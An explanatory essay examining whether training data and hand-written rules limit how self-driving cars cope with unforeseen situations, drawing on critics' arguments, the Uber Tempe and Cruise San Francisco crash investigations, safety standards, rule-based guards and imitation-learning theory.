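# Whether training data and anticipated scenarios limit how self-driving cars handle unforeseen situations

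## The argument, and how a self-driving system reaches a decision

A self-driving car has a computer that steers, accelerates and brakes, using cameras and other sensors to follow the road and traffic. Some systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), still need a driver to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. Others, such as Waymo's robotaxis, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, and its robotaxis had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

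Developers make driving software out of two materials. Part of it they write by hand, as explicit rules: stop at a red light, leave a set gap to a cyclist. The rest consists of neural networks, which are large arrays of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes those numbers over many examples until the network's output for each example comes close to the answer its developers wanted. The examples are the training data. An old objection to self-driving cars holds that neither material can deal with a situation nobody anticipated. Taken apart, it makes three claims:

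- The learned parts handle only what the training data represents.
- The hand-written parts handle only what the engineers foresaw.
- The learned parts are opaque, so nobody can say beforehand which situations will defeat the car.

If engineers know about a gap in the training data or anticipated scenarios, they can fill it or keep the car out of the situations it affects. The objection therefore depends on the claim that the system is opaque, because engineers can't do either if opacity keeps them from finding the gap.

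### Who makes the argument

In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks based his argument on the narrow one-way streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An edge case is an odd or rare situation that a driver must still handle. When a stopped vehicle blocks one of these streets, the right response depends on what the vehicle is. A gentle honk gets a texting driver to move, and a loud one can shame a plumber into moving a truck to a legal space. Any honk is rude when someone is helping a frail passenger into a car outside a home for the elderly. A driver stuck behind a garbage truck should take the first side street, but a delivery truck is worth following because it probably won't stop again soon. One morning, construction had closed the only legal way out of Brooks's own street, and he had to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. Most of these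 examples concern what a rule-writer would fail to foresee. Brooks also doubted that any neural network of the time could follow a police officer's gestures telling a group of drivers what order to go in.

Brooks concluded that driverless cars would come, but far later than enthusiasts promised. In the comments below the essay, a reader Brooks calls Brad objected that development teams copy every oddity they meet into a simulator and test a thousand variants of it. He argued that this keeps reducing the number of troublesome situations, and that the question is when few enough will remain. Brooks replied that the teams he spoke to all agreed on "a long tail that is going to take a long time to fill out".

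The long tail is the large set of situations that are individually rare but collectively common. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100,000 kinds of odd event and each happens once in a billion miles. No single kind would justify much of an engineer's time. Yet a car would meet an odd event every 10,000 miles on average, and a fleet driving a million miles a week would meet about 100 in that week.

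Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to the US road-safety agency NHTSA, puts more weight on the learned parts. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), she argued that networks fail at basic operations "when the world does not match their training data". She cites a robotaxi from the company Cruise that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected accurate laser measurements. Cummings adds that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it stays hidden until something triggers it. She also argues that these systems are opaque, citing phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 NHTSA had 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models, and Cummings called the cause "still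 a mystery".

She has gone further in interviews. She told Wood, in *Self-driving cars might never be able to drive themselves* (2021), that a network shown a million images of stop signs cannot recognise one that does not match those images exactly, so a strand of kudzu vine across the top fifth of a sign would make it fail. She offered this as an illustration and cited no test. Speaking to the podcast host Krietzberg in late 2024, she gave the example of a man juggling in the middle of a San Francisco intersection, who she was sure was in no company's training set. She contrasted this case, which engineers could fix with enough pictures of jugglers, with rotating emergency lights, which computer vision handles badly for reasons nobody knows how to correct. The example of the lights does not fit the claim about training data well. Police cars and fire engines do appear in recordings of city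 traffic, so the problem is probably not a lack of examples.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (2023) after a driverless car got stuck in concrete. In it, he quoted what he had said in a 2016 interview, that people can reason with common sense, "but the systems are just memorizing things". For example, a person who knows little about parades sees a crowd in the road and decides to stop and wait, while a car might fail to fit the crowd into its stored categories. His 2016 argument had rested partly on the example of bad weather, but in 2023 he conceded that rain and snow had become less of a problem.

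Edwin Olson, who runs the autonomous vehicle developer May Mobility, told Tech Brew in February 2026 that trying to collect every edge case is "the game of Pokemon" and "doesn't work very well", because new situations never stop coming. A sixteen-year-old fresh from driving lessons has seen very little but copes by reasoning. Olson thinks general-purpose vision software does a fairly good job with strange objects, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, but has trouble with strange behaviour. He expects a system that models how people act to need much less data than one that learns by rote, so he does not think the problem is beyond machines. Igal Raichelgauz of the AI firm Autobrains made a similar complaint in May 2026, after Waymo recalled almost 3,800 robotaxis because one had driven into a flooded road. Highways News, in *Self-driving cars lack common sense, says Autobrains CEO*,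 quotes him as saying that manufacturers train cars by "feeding examples". Both men lead companies that have their own driving technology to promote.

Developers concede much of the claim that these systems are opaque. Tomov (2026), an engineer at the robotaxi company Motional, describes a car that stops on a clear road in perfect weather, leaving the passenger, and even the engineer testing it, to wonder whether it detected a hazard or malfunctioned.

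### A mattress in the lane: the modular system

How far the three claims apply depends on how the system turns sensor data into a driving decision. A mattress lying in a freeway lane, for example, is lost cargo, a hazard that kills about 150 people a year in the United States, according to traffic reports cited in *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). At least one developer, Aurora, has planned for such obstacles. In *Prioritizing Safety*, Beuse (2024) describes Aurora's trucks detecting tyres, trashcans, mattresses and suitcases, then changing lane or edging around them.

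In a modular system, engineers split the work into separate stages with readable outputs between them. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical sequence, which handles the mattress as follows.

**Sensing.** Cameras record a pale rectangle on grey asphalt. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a low cluster of points above the road surface. Radar, which is best at measuring speed, may add further data. The car also locates itself on a detailed map to determine which lane the rectangle is in.

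**Perception.** Networks turn those signals into a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and usually a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". Engineers fix the list of classes before training. In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) describe how a detector can miss an object outside these classes, or assign it to a familiar class with too much confidence. Such an object or scene is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training examples in a way that affects the network's output. A system can detect objects without needing a class for them by looking for anything that sticks up from an otherwise flat road. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles* used this approach in 2016, combining a learned detector with road geometry.

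**Prediction.** The next stage forecasts where everything will be over the coming seconds. It predicts that the mattress will stay put, unless perception has labelled it a vehicle. It also predicts that the surrounding cars will keep moving and that the one ahead may swerve.

**Planning.** A hand-written planner typically draws up several candidate paths and gives each a cost, along the lines of

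cost = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × rule-breaking + w₃ × discomfort

where engineers choose the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. It then takes the cheapest path. Braking in the lane risks a collision from behind, and changing lane depends on the car alongside. Distance matters too. At 65 miles an hour (29 metres a second), with half a second of delay and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 85 metres to stop. A mattress that perception reports at 60 metres leaves only a swerve or a slower collision.

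**Control.** The last stage converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The claim about training data applies here mainly to perception, and the claim about foresight mainly to planning. A failure can also start in one stage and cause harm in another. Taha and colleagues imagine a heavy metal object in the lane that the detector classifies as trash. If the planner's rules reasonably allow driving over light litter, the car will hit the metal even though every rule works as written. Engineers can at least find the mistake afterwards, because the log records the label "trash".

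### The same mattress in an end-to-end system

In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into control commands. No stage has to output "mattress" or any other object label. The network passes the camera images through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a path that slows the car or steers it to the left.

Whether it does so depends on the training, which Nebot and Berrio Perez divide into two phases. In the first, imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. For each recorded moment, the procedure compares the network's steering and acceleration with the human's, works out how every number in the network contributed to the difference, and adjusts them all slightly, including those in the layer that receives the raw image. If the recordings contain drivers who slowed for things lying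 in the road, the network can learn to slow when it sees such things. In the simplest version, though, the procedure reduces the average difference over all the data, so a kind of scene that makes up one moment in ten million counts for one ten-millionth of that average. The second phase uses reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, largely in simulation, and receives rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins. Developers aim this phase at the rare and dangerous events that the recordings lack.

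The training distribution is the range of situations in the recordings and how often each occurred. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and odd pedestrian behaviour, although nobody programmed them to. This is evidence against the claim that software handles only what engineers foresaw, at least for systems without hand-written rules. It is weaker evidence against the claim that training data limits these systems. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute large networks' better performance on novel scenes to training on "a vastly larger distribution of real-world situations", so the additional data may have widened the limit without removing it.

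The training distribution is different from the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. A developer chooses the domain and can shrink it in a day. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo did this in November 2026, when it paused freeway rides nationwide after repeated construction-zone incidents. No one chooses the training distribution in that way or can describe it in full. A mattress on a dry freeway at noon may therefore be far outside the training distribution even though the conditions are well within the domain.

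### Deployed systems mix the two

Few systems match either description closely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "end-to-end" "increasingly overloaded". Many influential systems with this label in the survey keep structured intermediate outputs, such as a map of occupied space or a set of detected objects, and train them all to serve the final plan.

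Waymo's cars are a well-documented example of combining end-to-end training with separate safety checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts are trained together but which also produces readable objects and road layouts. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can describe a scene in words, contributes hints about unusual scenes. A separate validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. One reason Waymo gives for this design is that purely end-to-end systems "run the risk of black box failures" because it is hard to understand how they reach a decision. Waymo also uses this argument to promote itself over competitors. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that rivals'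 growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

The validation layer may not catch the mattress either. Waymo says that the layer is itself AI-based and that the readable objects make validation on the road possible. If the system never represents the mattress as an object, the layer may find nothing in the car's path.

Because of this mixing, newspaper versions of the argument can misdescribe how a car reaches a decision. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars meeting situations "that they have no script to handle". The word "script" fits a hand-written planner, but when a car's path comes mostly from a network, its response depends mostly on what the network has learned.

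### Three readings of "only what is in the data"

The claim that a network can respond only to what is in its data has at least three meanings, and critics slide between them.

On the literal reading, a network can handle only scenes it has recorded. Cummings's stop sign is an example of this reading, and so is Marcus's "memorizing" if he meant it strictly. One correct response to an unrecorded scene refutes it, and self-driving cars respond correctly to such scenes constantly, since no two trips have the same light, positions and traffic. Cummings could still be right about signs covered by kudzu, but someone would have to test that with partly covered signs.

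The statistical reading is more serious. On this reading, a network can handle new scenes if they resemble the training examples closely enough to have come from the same distribution, but its performance will decline outside that range. Marcus meant this when he said that results depend on how similar the test data is to the training data. A network that has seen plenty of road debris could therefore handle a new mattress, while one that has seen only clear lanes could not. To refute this reading, researchers would have to remove a whole kind of scene from the training data, confirm that it was gone, and show that the network handled that kind about as well as the kinds that stayed in. Footage of a robotaxi coping with something bizarre cannot settle the question, because outsiders do not know what was in its training set. The test also needs odd scenes in which stopping is the wrong response.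 Otherwise a network could pass by braking for anything unfamiliar, and phantom braking would be mistaken for good judgement. The test should also be closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions change what it sees next, because a car that swerves around the mattress then has to recover from a position that its human examples seldom occupied.

On the conceptual reading, a network can handle any scene built from concepts it has learned, however strange the combination, and fails when a scene calls for a concept it lacks. A network trained without any examples of mattresses could still handle one in its path if it had learned something equivalent to "solid thing resting on the road" and "go around". To refute this reading, researchers would have to show that a network responds correctly and consistently to a scene whose essential concept appeared nowhere in its training, including any text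 and images used before the driving data. They would also have to name the concept in advance. Otherwise no result could count against the claim, because a defender could say that the network had the concept whenever it succeeded and lacked it whenever it failed.

The conceptual reading is the hardest to refute and the least damaging to self-driving cars, because it probably holds for people as well. Marcus's driver at the parade already understands crowds and waiting. Olson's sixteen-year-old has had sixteen years to learn how objects fall and how people behave. A critic who concludes that self-driving cars cannot cope with the unforeseen needs either the statistical reading or evidence that a driving network's concepts are much more limited than a teenager's. Nobody can get that evidence just by inspecting the network's numbers, because they are not labelled with concepts.

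## How hand-written rules and categories fail on what engineers did not foresee

Engineers who write driving software by hand build their expectations into it. They choose the list of object classes and decide how objects in each class are likely to move. They write traffic law into the planner, label the map, and program responses to the events they expect, such as a collision or a failing sensor. When an input fits none of these expectations, the software assigns it to the closest category, as when a detector labels a metal object as trash, or to a catch-all such as "other". The car then acts on whatever the engineers assumed about that category. Investigators have published detailed records of two crashes in which this happened.

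### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving at about 44 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

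The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". A label could include a goal, an assumption about where the object was heading. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow that lane, and a bicycle could have the same goal. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still. Pedestrians had a set goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could still predict a pedestrian's path from their measured movement, but only while the label stayed the same. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as newly detected.

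The NTSB lists what the software made of the woman as the car approached:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
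| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors detected her in good time, about 350 feet (107 metres) away. She was crossing the road throughout, but no row of the table lists a crossing path. None of the labels allowed for one, and each time the system changed her label, it erased the measurements that would have shown she was crossing.

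The car therefore missed its chance to stop gently. According to the log, it was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, so it was about 46 metres away at 2.5 seconds. Even within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the software could brake, a car at that speed can stop in about 42 metres. The software didn't stop the car because it had just predicted that a bicycle would ride along the next lane.

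At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and its programmed emergency response took effect. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking beyond set limits, including a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. About 21 metres remained, and stopping at that maximum would have taken at least 27. To keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, the engineers had programmed the software to withhold braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and the operator had a chance to take over. After that second, another rule barred the software from using the maximum permitted braking merely to lessen a crash it could not prevent. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was still travelling at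 39 mph when the operator took the wheel.

The safety driver had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

The Tempe crash is better evidence that hand-written lists omit things their authors could easily have known than that some situations cannot be foreseen. Uber trained its operators to deal with pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely, and the test fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times. People at Uber had foreseen the situation, but nobody had written it into the list of goals.

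The repairs were also simple. Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and act without the one-second delay. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation, the new software recognised the woman at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this test itself, on the accident that prompted the changes, so the result is little evidence of how the software would handle other situations its engineers did not foresee.

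### San Francisco, October 2023

The second crash involved a driverless robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then set off again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) released the report of an investigation it had commissioned, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

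Unlike Uber's, Cruise's software labelled the woman correctly for most of the encounter. It had been tracking her as a pedestrian for more than 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her, and had forecast paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But the planner compared those forecasts only with the robotaxi's path, and did not account for what would happen if two other road users hit each other.

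She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. By then the software was losing track of her. A cruder check, which detected something in the road ahead, issued the braking command 0.25 seconds before contact. This slowed the car by only half a mile an hour, from 19.1 mph.

The dragging resulted from a programmed response. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car over out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on what the car had hit, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the collision seemed. The software inferred the point of impact from where it had last tracked the object. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, and its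 programmed response for that collision was to pull over.

An error in the map then removed a safeguard. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was acceptable to stay, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote assistance had connected, and reached 7.7 mph. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which triggered a routine for mechanical faults.

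Exponent found that the woman's changing classification did not contribute to the car pulling over, because the collision software treated everything except large objects such as vehicles as a vulnerable person. The error in this case was about her location. Cruise's software treated objects in its catch-all category cautiously, whereas Uber's assumed that anything labeled "other" would stay still.

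Exponent and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disagree about how much the software was at fault in the rest of the crash. Exponent concluded that the initial impact may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) cites Exponent's own calculation that a braking command at the moment she landed would have avoided contact. It also notes that the car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be clear by the time the car arrived.

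Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a person through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that the car did not need to foresee anything so specific. A pedestrian stuck in front of oncoming traffic might have run back the way she came, and a driver who slowed for that possibility would have been better prepared for what actually happened. This seems right, and it weakens the excuse that nobody could have listed the event in advance. There is no real disagreement about the dragging. Even Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

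### Rules that do not need a list

Many engineers would fix an incomplete list with a rule that doesn't need one, such as braking for any solid object in the path. The San Francisco crash partly supports this, because the check for occupied space worked after the pedestrian label had failed, though too late to help much.

In Tempe such a rule might have been enough. The software had detected an unidentified object partly in the SUV's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 26 metres ahead. Police found that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, not counting the time the brakes take to engage. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have done something similar, but Uber had switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo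 later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the NTSB also cites a track test by the British centre Thatcham Research, in which a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

Volvo's system also uses a list, which includes pedestrians, bicyclists and large animals. A rule without a list, which brakes for any object, leads to the false alarms that Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent. The car needs sensors that can tell a solid object from a cloud of steam, because if it brakes hard for steam it may be hit from behind. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it dropped the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

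A broad rule can also lead to the wrong action. The Cruise car drove on because of a broad and sensible rule, "After a collision, get out of traffic." Any such rule depends on an assumption about which action is safe, and someone still has to foresee the cases in which that action is unsafe.

### Can anyone measure the unknown?

No component broke in either crash. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures, and Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed. The industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that come from a system's performance limits, while another standard covers outright failures, according to BSI, the British standards body. The subject is usually called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

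The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. *What Is SOTIF*, by the simulation company Ansys, describes the priority as discovering unknown hazardous scenarios so that engineers can work on them. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* says developers must show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

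Under this scheme, the crossing in Tempe was a known hazard, since Uber trained people for it. The standard would have helped only if somebody had compared the training course with the software. The San Francisco case is closer to an unknown hazard, at least as a complete sequence of events.

ISO (2022) devotes part of the standard to evaluating the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. That sounds contradictory, but it is possible to estimate how often something happens without knowing what it will be. If a type of harm occurs at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is

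e^(−rN)

which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A fleet that has driven N miles without such harm can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3/N.

Cruise's driving record before October 2023 was too short to expose the flaw in its collision software. Its cars had driven about five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, which rules out rates above roughly one injury per 1.7 million miles. After the crash that month, Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations, and estimated that the flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To rule out a rate of one per 100 million miles, Cruise would have needed 300 million miles without such a collision, on similar roads and without any software change that affected the risk.

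Developers can also use a log of odd events to estimate how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers have logged 1,000 odd events, 50 of which were each the only one of its kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they have yet to find, puts the chance at about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide events into kinds, and it leaves out any event that nobody noticed.

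Developers can set an upper limit on how often unforeseen hazards will cause harm on roads like those they have already driven, but they can't learn from that number what the hazards are. Cruise could estimate how often its flaw would occur only after a crash showed the company what to look for.

### Hand-written checks on learned planners

Hand-written rules remain in use even as learned planners have taken over more of the driving, and by 2026 researchers had tried many ways of combining the two. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports that the strongest recent planners on the nuPlan benchmark combine learning with rules that select or refine a path, although the benchmark gives them perfect information about surrounding objects. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a design called SafetyNet, in which a simple rule-based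 layer alters a network's path if it is physically impossible for the car to follow, breaks a traffic rule, or is likely to end in a collision.

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, measured what such a layer adds. They took a trained end-to-end system called TransFuser v6 and, without retraining it, placed five rules between its output and the simulated car's controls. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply at speed. Most of them start from the highest speed at which the car can still stop in the distance available:

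v = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

With 30 metres free and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the limit is about 19 metres per second, or 42 mph. If the car is going faster, the guard replaces the network's command with the closest one the rules permit, which in practice means less throttle or more brake. To detect obstacles, the guard uses both the network's labelled detections and raw radar, which registers any solid object. It considers only objects close to the planned path, so the car doesn't brake for every parked vehicle on a bend.

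The researchers tested the guarded system in a simulator on Fail2Drive, a benchmark that stages each hazard once with familiar objects and once with altered ones. On the altered routes, clean completions rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. The system hit pedestrians on 3.0% of routes, down from 6.3%, and roughly halved its collisions with fixed obstacles. In one case the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it, but the guard stopped the car because the radar had detected something solid. On the familiar routes, clean completions fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. The figures for the unguarded system come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, not from a new run alongside the guarded one, so the one-point drop may be noise, though the ten-point gain probably is not.

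The guard made the car safer but slower. The car drove too slowly on 92.0% of the altered routes, up from 72.3%, and ran out of time more often. The guard can slow the car or limit its steering, but it cannot plan a different route. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car. A simulator records that as a timeout, but on a real street the stationary car may block an ambulance.

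Perception limits the guard more. Like Waymo's validation layer, the guard can miss whatever the network fails to represent, unless the radar detects it. A rule-based expert that reads true object positions from the simulator loses less than 2% of its score on the altered routes, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in seeing the scene correctly. None of the five rules would have kept the Cruise car still either, because they apply to what is ahead of a car and the woman was underneath it. The rules also would not help with the police officer's hand signals that worried Brooks, because a car can misread those without speeding, running a light or heading for anything solid.

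Designers also have to decide how readily a safety check should intervene. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) warns that filters that correct each control command separately can ignore the plan for the next few seconds, making the car short-sighted and overcautious. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes loosening the filter when the network is confident and tightening it when it is not. In preliminary trials on F1TENTH, a platform for small-scale racing cars, this method matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter within the intended conditions and the safety of the strictest one outside them. It works only if the network's confidence falls when the network is wrong, but the detectors described earlier are too confident when they assign strange objects to familiar classes.

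## What a network learns from recorded driving, and why it can fail outside it

Hand-written guards can only adjust a path that a network has already proposed. The network learns to propose paths through training, which for most end-to-end systems still means copying recorded drivers. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) call this the dominant method and argue that collecting more data will not, on its own, remove its weaknesses. They point to the objective that training minimises and to what happens once the network's own actions determine where the car is.

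### The imitation objective

A developer starts with N recorded moments. For each moment i, the recording holds the situation sᵢ (camera images, the car's speed, the intended route) and the expert's action aᵢ. The network, with all its adjustable numbers written together as θ, turns the same situation into an action π_θ(sᵢ). A loss function ℓ measures how far apart the two actions are. Imitation learning then looks for

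θ̂ = arg min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

which means the numbers that make the average error over the recorded moments as small as possible. The loss can be very simple. For SimLingo, a widely used camera-based research model, it adds up the gaps between the network's planned points and the expert's, once for the shape of the path and once for progress along it, as Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoG-DAgger*.

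A network could reach a low average error by memorising the recordings it trains on, so developers keep some recordings out of training and measure the error on those too. If this held-out error is also low, the network will probably do about as well, on average, in new situations from the same distribution as the training data. Most situations in an ordinary commute come from that distribution.

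Training measures a network's errors only on the situations in its recordings. Suppose a network must learn a car's braking distance from recordings made between 20 and 30 mph. If v is the speed in mph, the formulas v²/20 and 2.5v − 30 both fit the distances in feet nearly equally well. They never differ by more than 1.25 feet in that range, so it is hard to tell from noisy recordings which is right. At 70 mph, the first gives 245 feet and the second gives 145. The first is roughly right, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, but a network that learned the second would have done about as well in training.

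If a network has trained only on clear lanes, versions of it that would brake, swerve or drive straight on when they meet a mattress can all have the same average error on the recordings. Which version a developer gets depends on the network's design, the random numbers it started from, and whatever regularities in the clear-lane data happen to carry over. Low training error therefore gives no assurance that the network will succeed outside its training distribution, but the training objective doesn't imply that it will fail there either. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that scenario coverage "defines the learnable boundary" of such systems. The formula supports only the weaker claim that coverage limits the situations in which held-out error is evidence of how a system will perform.

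### Every drive goes beyond the recordings

Almost no camera image on a drive repeats a training image, so the claim that a network can handle only what is in its training data is not literally true. A more careful critic would say that networks can interpolate between recorded examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested that idea in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, using a strict definition of interpolation. They treated each image as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. All possible weighted averages of the training images make up the convex hull of the training set. A new image counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and as extrapolation if it falls outside.

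With one coordinate the hull is just a range: if the recorded speeds run from 20 to 30 mph, 25 is inside. With thousands of coordinates, a new point has to be unexceptional in every direction at once, and there is nearly always some direction in which it sticks out. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero unless the number of training points exceeds about

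2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100, the formula gives about 11 trillion. For a colour picture 32 pixels square, which has 3,072 dimensions, it gives a number with 459 digits.

Balestriero and colleagues repeated the count on the 512 internal features of a trained image classifier, to check whether the result held only for raw pixels. They used random subsets of these features. For a standard set of about a million photographs, 90% of test images fell inside the hull with ten features, 26% with twenty and 1% with thirty. Under this definition, networks extrapolate almost constantly, and many still classify well.

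This result does not contradict the statistical reading. New images of a clear lane and of a mattress in that lane both lie outside the hull, so hull membership cannot help predict which one a network will get wrong. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a network generalises, and they call for better geometric definitions.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had measured in the wrong space. He compressed the 128 outputs of a classifier's last internal layer into a few numbers. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images did lie inside the hull. A test image's distance from the training examples was more informative than whether it lay inside the hull. The closer it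 was to a training example, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, and the pattern was stronger in better networks.

Bonnasse-Gahot used handwritten digits and tiny photographs, which are very different from traffic, but his finding matches what the statistical reading predicts. It also refines that prediction in a way that matters for driving, because the relevant distance is measured in the network's own features. A mattress and a shredded tyre may look nothing alike in pixels, but if the network's features capture little more than "solid thing lying on the road", the two will be close together in those features, and recordings of tyres will help with mattresses.

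### Small errors carry a car away from its data

Unlike an image classifier's answer, a driving network's steering affects its next input. This soon leads the network into situations outside the expert's distribution, which breaks the assumption behind the held-out error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let ε be the chance that the network makes a mistake at any one step, measured in situations the expert encountered, and let T be the number of steps in a drive. If every mistake stayed isolated, the expected number would be Tε. A mistake can instead leave the car somewhere the expert never was, such as half a metre off the centre of the lane with its nose pointing at the kerb. The measured ε doesn't apply there. In the worst case the network makes a mistake at every remaining step, and if each bad step costs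 at most 1, the added cost can reach

T²ε

If ε = 0.001 and the network makes ten decisions a second for one minute, then T = 600. Isolated mistakes would add up to 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 bad steps. The bound is 600 × 600 × 0.001 = 360 bad steps, which is more than half of the minute.

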